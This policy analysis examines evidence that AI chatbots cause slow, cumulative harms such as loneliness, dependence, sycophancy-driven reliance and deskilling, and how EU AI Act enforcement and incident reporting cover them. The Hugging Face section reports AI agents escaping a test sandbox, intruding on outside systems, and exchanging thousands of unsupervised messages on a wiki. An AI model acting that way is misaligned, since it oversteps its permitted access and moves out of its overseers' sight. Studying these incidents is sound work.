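In the largest trial, a French study titled *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked one group of adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while a control group carried on as usual. Loneliness and depressive feelings rose in the first group, life satisfaction fell, and people ate dinner alone more often. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports that the trial had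 12,365 participants and that they found the conversations pleasant. Fréget suggested to Osmonbekov that some conversations may prolong brooding and leave people less inclined to go out.

The result is hard to explain by lonely people choosing chatbots, because the conversations were assigned at random. But the people assigned to them were told to confide in a chatbot every day, which some would never have done otherwise, so the result may apply less to users who choose to do so.

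In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and blocked the main services in their browsers. Most participants used AI for practical tasks, not for company, but the two-week group still became less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.10 SD. The difference remained two weeks after the trial. Some participants had asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas instead of asking ChatGPT.

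The trial found no effect on mood or general well-being. In the one-day group, 26% of participants dropped out, compared with 14% in the two-week group. Participants also knew whether they had given up AI, which could have affected how they described their social lives. These problems make the estimate less reliable than the French one, though both effects are in the same direction.

#### What a month of warmth does

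*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to showing how dependence develops. The researchers adjusted a model's internal activity to produce five versions, from cold and formal to very warm and eager for a relationship. They assigned each of 2,028 British adults one version to talk with briefly every weekday for four weeks.

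At first, people found the warm versions more engaging than the cold ones by 11 points out of 100, but by the twentieth conversation the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Yet users of the warm versions reported more sadness when conversations ended, and this sadness grew over the month. About 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which the researchers treat as a sign of dependence. People became most attached to a moderately warm version, and the warmest one put them off.

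The researchers would expect one additional case of this pattern for every 11 people who had emotional conversations with a warm version. If the companion app's 40 million users were affected at the same rate, that would be about 3.6 million people. This estimate is relative to a cold chatbot that discusses politics, which few people would choose for company. The pattern is not a medical diagnosis, and the warm versions had no measurable effect, good or bad, on loneliness or mental health over the month.

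In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) ran five studies, one of them three weeks long, with 3,075 people. Users of an AI system that habitually agreed with them became nearly as likely to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family, and less satisfied with their dealings with real people. Most participants still preferred this version when they had a choice, so user ratings would be a poor way for a provider to detect this harm.

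#### Benefits and null results

Some trials found that chatbots reduced loneliness. *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2025) describes the longest of these trials, which followed 120 severely lonely Chinese students for five months. Those who used the companion app Replika were less lonely after one, three and five months than those who received the usual counselling and health education. But the group was small, and the students probably knew what result the researchers hoped for. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a six-week trial with American students, found that loneliness fell faster among those who used an AI well-being app and that their sense of belonging rose.

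A Canadian trial found neither harm nor much benefit from texting a chatbot. First-year students spent two weeks texting a chatbot, texting another student or writing a short journal. The chatbot improved students' mood compared with the journal, but only the students who texted each other became less lonely (UBC News, *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, 2026).

These results conflict less than they appear to, because the trials compared chatbots with different alternatives and studied different people. A chatbot may well be better company than a journal but worse than a classmate. A severely lonely student has little company for a chatbot to displace, while an ordinary adult may give up time with friends. An app designed to improve well-being may also do more good than a general chatbot. Li and colleagues make a similar point about social media, where heavier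 use was associated with better moods in some teenagers and worse moods in others.

AI use seems likely to make ordinary adults slightly lonelier on average, but to benefit some isolated people. Dependence on AI fits the definition of cumulative harm well. In Kirk's trial, a single conversation had no effect on people's wish for AI company a month later, while a month of conversations with a warm version of the AI increased it.

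Whether the harm can be traced to one provider depends on the trial. Fréget's participants chose their own tools and Zhao's gave up all assistants at once, so neither result can be attributed to a single company. Kirk and Ibrahim varied one feature of a model, and a provider could do the same with its own product before release. OpenAI has already shown that such research is possible by working with MIT on a four-week experiment that measured loneliness, emotional dependence and problematic use (*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, 2025).

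### Skills and sameness

People who hand tasks to AI may lose the ability to do them. In Zhao and colleagues' trial, participants who had given up AI for two weeks felt 0.18 SD more competent than the others two weeks later. This result is about perceived competence, which may differ from actual skill.

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025) directly measured the performance of nearly a thousand Turkish secondary-school pupils who were given different kinds of help with mathematics practice. Pupils with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice than pupils without one, but 17% worse in a later exam taken without the chatbot. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the loss. The study covered only a few lessons, but any provider could repeat it before selling a tutoring product.

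Experienced professionals may also lose skills when they use AI. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. When working without AI, doctors found at least one growth in 28% of examinations before the clinics introduced it and in 22% afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so changes in the patients or the workload could explain the fall. If the doctors did lose skill, the harm is cumulative and fairly easy to trace, because a clinic knows which system it bought.

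When AI makes people's work more alike, the harm is harder to notice because each user may be better off. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked about 300 people to write very short stories, some with ideas from an AI model. Readers preferred the stories written with AI ideas, but those stories were also more alike. This is a small-scale example of systemic harm, similar in kind to five employers using one screening model. A provider can compare its own model's answers before release, but it cannot tell how alike a whole country's writing will become, because that depends on how many people use the same few models.

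### Young workers

Cumulative harm to employment would matter most to many people, but the evidence on it is the hardest to interpret. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that US employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. *Generative AI* (Banque de France, 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring (reported by Head Topics, 2026, in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*).

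The French and American findings are compatible. If a firm fills its vacancies with experienced people instead of graduates, its headcount stays the same while young people's employment falls, so a study of young workers would find a large gap that a study of headcount would miss.

Canada's result depends more on the comparison, because hiring of young people there also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. If it fell by, for example, 12% in exposed jobs and 10% in the others, a weak economy could explain most of the fall, and only the remaining 2 points would suggest an effect of AI. Even those might have another cause, such as technology firms correcting for overhiring a few years earlier. The true effects may also differ between countries, because labour laws and the speed of AI adoption vary.

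If AI is responsible, the harm could be both systemic and cumulative, since people who never get a first job in a profession cannot become its experienced members ten years later. Tracing the harm to one provider looks close to impossible, because these studies group people by occupation, which does not show whose model an employer uses. A provider could estimate before release which tasks its model can do, but employers decide whether to respond by hiring fewer graduates.

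### From an average to a cause

Even a perfect trial cannot identify which users a chatbot's warmth has harmed. Suppose 18% of people who use a reserved chatbot come to want it more while liking it less, compared with 27% of those who use a warm one, which is roughly the gap Kirk and colleagues found for warm, emotional conversations. Of every 27 affected users of the warm chatbot, 18 would probably have been affected anyway and 9 would not, but nothing in their conversations shows which nine. A regulator could reasonably ask the provider to make the chatbot less warm, but an affected user who blamed the warmth would have only a one-in-three chance of being right.

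Competition between providers makes cumulative harm harder to measure. If a lonely user has three chatbots and one company withdraws its product, the user may talk more to the other two. A study of that withdrawal would then find no change in loneliness, and each of the three companies could truthfully report that its own product makes no difference. Zhao and colleagues avoided this problem by blocking more than thirty services together, but they could not tell which one mattered.

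Even a long trial may not detect systemic harm, because people in the control group live in the same society as the AI users and can be affected too.

### A trial that could settle the matter

The best design would be a randomised trial that lasts at least a year and covers several providers' products. Some users of each product would receive the normal version, and others would receive a version with one suspect feature reduced, such as warmth, flattery or memory of past conversations. Comparing results across products would show whether a harm comes from one company's design or from chatbots in general.

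Evidence on the effects of AI memory is limited. *Tailored to you* (2026), a five-day trial with 992 people, found that personalised models changed how people sought advice and shared information, but Kirk's four-week trial found that memory mostly had no effect.

A group that abstains from AI would be useful but hard to recruit. At the $40 a week that Zhao and colleagues offered, a year without AI would cost $2,080 per person, and anyone who accepted would probably be unlike most users. Comparing users of different versions of a product avoids most of this difficulty.

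For a simple comparison between two groups, the number of people needed for an 80% chance of detecting an effect is roughly:

people per group ≈ 15.7 ÷ (effect in SD)²

To detect an effect of 0.10 SD, like the one on loneliness, a trial needs about 1,570 people per group. If 30% drop out over the year, it must start with about 2,240 per group. Detecting an effect as small as that of covert persuasion, 0.034 SD, takes about 13,600 per group even without dropouts. Careful measurements at the start can reduce these numbers, but most existing trials are too small to detect effects of this size. Zhao and colleagues planned their trial to detect an effect of 0.3 SD, three times the one they found.

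Every month, the researchers would measure loneliness, time spent with other people, political views and performance on tasks done without AI. They would have to decide in advance which changes count as harm because, as Li and colleagues point out, good advice also changes what people believe and do. If the gap between the groups widens from the first month to the twelfth, the harm accumulates, whereas a gap that stays the same means the harm is real but does not accumulate. There is a hint of accumulation in Zhao's trial, where the difference in daily social contact grew over the two weeks.

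Researchers can follow up with people a year after a trial. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) did so with participants in a trial that had assigned 89 of them to five weeks of social and emotional conversations with chatbots. But 89 people are far too few to detect small effects, and the assigned conversations had ended long before the follow-up.

Measuring systemic effects also requires randomising whole schools, firms or towns. If a student asks AI for help instead of her classmates, they lose some company too, even if they never use AI. A trial that randomises individual students would count the classmates as unaffected and underestimate the harm. Randomising 40 schools would capture this harm, although the precision of the result would depend more on the number of schools than the number of students. To study employment, a large company could introduce AI tools to its offices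 in random order, and researchers could compare how many young people each office hires. This would still miss graduates who find work elsewhere.

Completing such a trial before release would delay a product by a year. A provider could instead run a four-week trial like Kirk's first, then start the long one with a small share of users who consent, with a plan for withdrawing anyone who becomes seriously unwell. Technology companies already test different versions of their products on random groups of users. They would mainly need to keep the groups fixed for a year, ask people how they are, and let independent researchers publish the answers.

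## What the rules cover on paper and in enforcement

The AI Act does not require any provider to run a year-long trial of this kind. How hard a company has to look for harm that builds up slowly depends on which risks the rules list and what regulators ask about. AI laws and policies mostly deal with faults that a tester can find in a single product. The AI Office's first questions to providers have mainly been about security, outside testing, monitoring and copyright.

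### Which risks AI laws and policies name

The largest count of which risks AI laws, standards and policies cover comes from the MIT AI Risk Initiative and CSET, a Georgetown University think tank that keeps an archive of these documents called AGORA. In a pilot, the researchers compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents. They chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 and had it record which risks each of more than 950 documents covers. The current version uses over 1,000 documents in AGORA as of 23 March 2026.

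| Risks that the most documents cover | Risks that the fewest documents cover |
|---|---|
| Security weaknesses and attacks on AI systems | AI welfare and rights |
| Governance failure | Risks from several agents interacting |
| Lack of capability or robustness | Economic and cultural devaluation of human effort |
| Loss of privacy | Centralisation of power |
| Lack of transparency | Environmental harm |

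By examining its own product, a provider can look for every risk in the first column except governance failure. Most risks in the second column depend on how many products are in use and how they affect one another.

The map shows what American lawmakers worry about better than it shows what companies must do. Most of the documents are American, and many of those are federal proposals, so a bill that never passed counts as much as the AI Act. The MIT AI Risk Initiative also warns that the language model tends to overstate coverage in texts that contain governance language. Since nearly every document in the archive is about governance, that tendency may partly explain why "governance failure" ranks so high. The model was also chosen using a test on only six documents, and a systematic validation study is still under way.

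Franklin (2026), in *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, took fewer documents and judged how strong each one is. The 21 instruments include the AI Act, the DSA, the Bletchley Declaration (a statement that governments signed at a summit in 2023) and the safety frameworks of leading AI companies. Franklin scored each of them against 29 risks:

- 0 if the instrument does not mention the risk;
- 1 if it mentions the risk but requires and recommends nothing specific;
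- 2 if it has specific provisions;
- 3 if it also has a way to enforce them.

The 609 scores average 0.64. Alignment and control, which covers models that do things their developers did not intend, scores highest at 1.04. Human and societal risks average 0.35, and economic and systemic risks 0.30. Safeguards against the loss of human skills score close to zero in all 21 instruments.

Franklin alone made these judgements, but has published the reasoning behind them. The average is also a poor measure of protection, because it weights every instrument equally. A worker in France benefits from the strongest rule that applies there, however many weak ones exist elsewhere. Suppose the AI Act scored 3 on job losses and the other 20 instruments scored 0. The average would be 3 ÷ 21, or about 0.14, even though every company that sells AI in the EU would have an enforceable duty.

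Franklin's explanation for the pattern is that AI companies already run safety tests and publish information about their models, so rules about those things are easy to write. A rule about job losses would need labour ministries, schools and welfare systems to act together, and no institution coordinates their response to harm from AI. Franklin suggests requiring companies to report AI-driven workforce changes above a certain size, much as banks report large exposures to a single borrower. These reports could reveal a decline in hiring that no single employer's figures would show.

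Both counts leave out ordinary labour and competition law, so the figures are consistent with the view that those laws should deal with societal harm. The counts do show that AI-specific rules have not taken over that role.

A document can also name a risk without making clear which products it covers. In the 2023 appliedAI study, experts judged 18% of AI uses to be high-risk and 42% not to be, and left about 40% unclassified. The true share of high-risk uses could have been anywhere from 18% to 58%, whereas the Commission had estimated 5% to 15%. But lawmakers had not yet settled the list of uses and its exceptions, so the study is better evidence of how unclear the draft was than of how companies would fare under the present Act.

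### What companies choose to assess

Franklin gave the highest scores to company frameworks. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published a framework describing which capabilities would make a model too dangerous to release without stronger safeguards. Each framework averages 2.3 on alignment and control, compared with 1.3 for the AI Act. On economic and systemic risks, Anthropic's framework scores 0.3 and Google DeepMind's scores 0.

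The figure of 2.3 cannot be quite right, because Franklin also reports that no company document scores 3 on any single risk, and scores of 2 or less cannot average more than 2. The contrast between the two kinds of risk is large enough that correcting the figure would not remove it.

Franklin thinks companies write rules about the risks that overlap with their commercial interests, because a model that seems safe is easier to sell. They have less reason to bind themselves on market concentration or job losses, which they contribute to. Another, more innocent explanation is that these frameworks set conditions for releasing a model, and it is hard to name a capability at which a model starts to make a country's graduates unemployable.

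Companies can change their voluntary frameworks when they like. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the capabilities its framework tracks, and in September Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own. Both have signed the Code of Practice, which requires them to assess manipulation whatever their frameworks contain.

Companies test for a wider range of harms than their frameworks suggest. Anthropic's September 2025 report on Claude Sonnet 4.5 included tests of political even-handedness and of the model's tendency to flatter users. A month later, OpenAI announced it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models. These are close to the harms that Kirk, Ibrahim and their colleagues measured in trials. However, a company can run such tests on a model's replies alone, which may show that the model encourages people to rely on it but not whether anyone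 does.

A signatory must act on a bad result if it has identified the harm as a systemic risk in the Code's open search. Otherwise, it can largely decide for itself whether to publish the result and whether to delay the release.

### What the AI Office can demand

The AI Office has had enforcement powers over providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes them as a series of increasingly severe steps:

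1. Under Article 91, it can demand documents and information.
2. If these are insufficient, or if the scientific panel raises an alert about systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code.
3. Under Article 93, it can require a provider to comply with its duties or reduce a risk. In the most serious cases, it can have the model restricted or taken off the market.

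Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that the Commission can also fine a company for refusing corrective measures or supplying incomplete information.

A provider can avoid the later steps by offering commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding. Christoph compares this with competition law, where companies often settle cases by promising to change their conduct. The procedure might suit slow harms better than a fine. For example, a chatbot provider could promise to make its model less flattering and pay for an independent year-long trial, without anyone first having to prove that the flattery broke the law. But the procedure applies to systemic risks as the Act defines them, so a provider could still object that the harm is not specific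 to the most advanced models.

Some models will escape enforcement for a while. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), models that were already on the market before 2 August 2025 have a transitional period that ends in August 2027. Enforcement is also difficult for models that anyone can download, because taking one off the market doesn't remove the copies people already have.

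### The first requests

On 24 August, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, had found the supervision very cooperative until then.

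Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told the news site Euractiv in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the Commission had asked laboratories how they prevent people, or an AI, from stealing their models. It also asked how much access outside evaluators get, what companies do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor how models are used after release. More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with copyright rules, since many had published little or nothing about their training data.

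If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a second request and then impose a fine. It did not write to every provider, because it had already been in close contact with some.

Only one of these topics, the monitoring of use, bears directly on slow harm. A company that answers fully might have to reveal whether it tracks how many people talk to its chatbot for hours every night. But a company could also answer the question by describing a system that looks only for hackers and people trying to build bombs.

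The AI Office has reason to start with security, because several serious incidents came to light that summer and a stolen model could cause irreversible harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* also lists threats to fundamental rights, alongside the Code's four risks, among the large-scale risks that providers must address, so the Commission has not limited itself to those four in principle.

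Slower harms may get more attention later. In November, the Act's Advisory Forum, which represents companies and civil society, held its second meeting. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Forum members discussed AI companions and AI agents as possible subjects for their advice. The AI Office does not have to follow that advice.

### Who does the work

The AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, including 34 in its regulation and compliance team and 38 in its AI safety team. These figures come from a Commission official cited in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget.

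The Code's drafters expected 5 to 15 providers to follow its safety chapter. With 15 providers, the AI safety team would have two to three people for each. They would have to read a company's risk assessments, check its tests and follow its incidents, while the company may have hundreds of staff working on the same models. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 people for this supervision by 2030.

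Five members of the European Parliament warned the Commission in May that the AI Office's resources did not match its tasks. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* adds that the AI Office and its outside evaluators had struggled to get access to some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos. Since August, the AI Office has been able to demand access, but it still needs staff who know how to use that access.

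Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit, told Soares that the AI Office should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. Touzet suggested cyber risks as a possible starting point, but would not ignore biological risks or loss of control just because nothing visible had happened yet. This is sensible advice for a small team, but it leaves little time for a companion app built on a less capable model. If one evaluator had a year to study either help with biological weapons or loneliness, most people would choose biological weapons, though more staff would let the office do more of both.

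An open letter that Uuk summarises raises the related problem that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. Its signatories, who include the think tank The Future Society and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, want the EU to be able to verify those declarations, including how much computation a company used and how its models performed in tests. Verifying a company's claims about its users would be harder, because the company holds nearly all the data.

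### National authorities and the Omnibus

National authorities will supervise most high-risk systems, such as CV-ranking tools, and many were slow to prepare. Each member state had to name a single point of contact by 2 August 2025. By March 2026, only 8 of the 27 had notified the Commission, according to a European Parliament briefing cited in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. The delay matters less now that the high-risk duties for Annex III uses start in December 2027, but naming a point of contact is a much smaller task than hiring people who can test recruitment software.

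The AI Office has drafted a template for the fundamental-rights assessments that banks and public bodies must carry out under Article 27, and is taking comments until 15 January 2027. Uuk reports that deployers will have to use the final template and send the results to their national authority. The template could help with joint effects if it required deployers to name the underlying model in a standard way, because an authority could then quickly count how many banks rely on the same one.

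As proposed, the Omnibus also made the AI Office the only supervisor of AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, and of AI built into very large platforms and search engines. Writing in May, while negotiations continued, Christoph expected these changes to stretch the AI Office further.

This arrangement would improve oversight of the companion app. The provider runs the app on its own model, so one supervisor could examine both the model's behaviour and what happens to users. But the provider would have no new duties. The AI Office could enforce the transparency rules and the prohibitions, but could not order a study of dependence simply because 40 million people use the app.

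The supermarket chain's office agent would be harder to supervise, because one company made the model and another made the agent. The AI Office would supervise the model's maker and a national authority the agent's maker, while the agents of dairies abroad might have other supervisors. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents complicate the division of responsibilities between national authorities and the AI Office, and that this could delay action. If agents in three countries pushed up the price of milk, the authorities would first have to discover that they were dealing with the same problem.

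### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an internal test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The breach became an early test of the Act's reporting duty, and in some ways a favourable one, because it was sudden, had an identifiable victim and left technical traces.

Under Article 55, a provider in the systemic-risk class must report a serious incident and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Commission published a template for these reports in November 2025. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, notes that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), only the EU and China had adopted mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose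 AI by July 2025.

According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026), OpenAI says it became aware of the problem only after Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion. The Code's five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach starts when the company becomes aware of it, even if the intrusion began weeks earlier. A company that monitors its models badly may therefore get more time than one that monitors them well, although poor monitoring can itself breach other duties.

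OpenAI notified the AI Office. Brando Benifei, who leads the European Parliament's work on AI, still complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog", according to The Next Web. He may have been referring only to members of Parliament, since the Act does not require providers to inform them.

#### Was it covered at all?

The Act exempts research, testing and development of models that are not yet on the market. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but MLex (2026) reports that nobody is sure how this applies when a model escapes from a test that was meant to be contained. OpenAI attributed the breach mainly to an internal research model that it had never released. DW reported that the other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale, which strengthens the case that the duty applied.

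Herbosch and Bastians (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that this breach was reportable but that future ones may not be. If a similar breach involved only unreleased models, the provider would have a much better argument for not reporting it. The Commission has suggested that using a model inside a company might count as placing it on the market, but it would decide case by case. If the courts accepted that reading, it would close much of this gap in reporting.

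The laws of California, New York and Illinois are no clearer on this case. They define a reportable incident identically, and three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, such as an injury. LawAI, a legal research institute, could not say with confidence that the breach triggered any duty to report under these laws.

#### Two more incidents

Other incidents involving OpenAI's agents soon became public. In one, agents had spent two months passing messages to each other on a dormant German-language wiki, leaving about 18,000 posts. In another, agents had targeted RubyGems, a software package registry.

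| Incident | Who brought it to light | Report to the AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Hugging Face | Yes |
| German wiki | Outside researchers | Accounts differ |
| RubyGems | Outside researchers | None by 18 September |

According to The Next Web, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that a report on the wiki case had arrived but would not give its date. Euractiv writes in *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that OpenAI did not report the incident. It infers from the three cases that OpenAI may be reading "serious" narrowly. OpenAI maintains that its agents used RubyGems for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm they had tried to exploit security flaws.

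The law leaves some room for a narrow reading. Nobody has shown that the wiki posts injured anyone or that anything was stolen, so none of the Code's deadlines clearly applies. Yet thousands of messages between unsupervised agents are the sort of early sign a regulator would want to see, and a reporting duty that begins only after damage occurs will tend to miss them.

#### What followed

Foo reported on 31 July that the Commission was talking to OpenAI and Anthropic (*EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). Anthropic had disclosed that one of its models gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Virkkunen said in October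 that the first requests covered, among other things, whether laboratories run their models in environments the models cannot break out of.

Uuk reports that the Commission followed up in November by asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Four months after the breach became public, the AI Office was still at the first of its three steps.

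That is not necessarily slow. The Commission opened its first DSA cases within months of gaining its powers, and Christoph notes that none led to a fine in the first year. But the breach involved a known company, a known victim and a provider that admitted responsibility, and a case about dependence on chatbots would start with none of these.

### Why slow harm rarely triggers a report

Article 73 sets a separate reporting duty for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes it as an early-warning system that should help authorities spot "potentially harmful patterns". According to Taylor Wessing (2025), the deadlines start when a provider establishes a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between its system and a serious incident. This condition works well for hacking, where server logs can connect an intrusion to a particular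 model. Slow harm can fail to meet it, even if the total damage is enormous.

Suppose a similar duty applied to the companion app with 40 million users. Each year 5% of them would develop a serious depressive illness anyway, and the app raises this to 5.1%. The figures are:

cases that would have happened anyway = 40,000,000 × 5% = 2,000,000

extra cases = 40,000,000 × 0.1% = 40,000

chance that the app caused a given case = 40,000 ÷ 2,040,000 ≈ 2%

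The app makes 40,000 people seriously ill every year, but they are among 2,040,000 cases of serious illness. The chance that the app caused any given case is therefore about 2%, which hardly counts as a reasonable likelihood. The app's provider could examine every case and correctly conclude each time that it had nothing to report.

The harm is visible only when large groups are compared. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 5.1%, a trial would need about 750,000 people in each group. No university could easily recruit that many, but the provider, with 40 million users, could. Under a duty that begins with a known incident, the provider has little reason to run the trial, because the result might create a new obligation.

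A slow harm also has no obvious date from which a deadline could run. If users' friendships weaken over two years, the provider may see a slight rise in evening use in March, some complaints in June and a worrying internal survey in November. At each stage, a cautious lawyer could advise waiting for better evidence.

The requirement that an incident be serious is a further obstacle. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* discusses how hard it is to set a uniform threshold for a serious incident, and any threshold for single events will exclude small ones. Nobody would call a two-euro overcharge a serious incident, even if a pricing tool repeats it ten million times.

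Medicines regulators have a partial solution. In the EU, manufacturers must report suspected side effects without first proving that the drug caused them. Regulators pool the reports and check whether a complaint is unusually common for one drug. Suppose 4% of complaints about chatbots in general mentioned withdrawal from friends, but 12% of those about the companion app did. The difference would be a good reason to ask the provider for a proper study, but it would not prove that the app had isolated anyone, because publicity about the app could also explain it.

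The AI Office has some of what it would need to do the same. Mätzler notes that it has launched tools for complaints and whistleblowers, and a reporting channel for companies that build on general-purpose models. However, the complaints tool is for suspected breaches of the Act, which do not include a user becoming lonelier. The Office would also have to invite reports of harm and sort them by product.

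A request under Article 91 does not require an incident, so the AI Office could also ask the largest chatbot companies what their own research shows about people who use their products for several hours a day. A company whose model is in the systemic-risk class might reply that dependence is not a systemic risk under the Act, but it would have to explain its reasoning. The companion app's model is outside that class, so the Office would probably have to tie its questions to whether the model could be designated as systemic-risk because of its impact.
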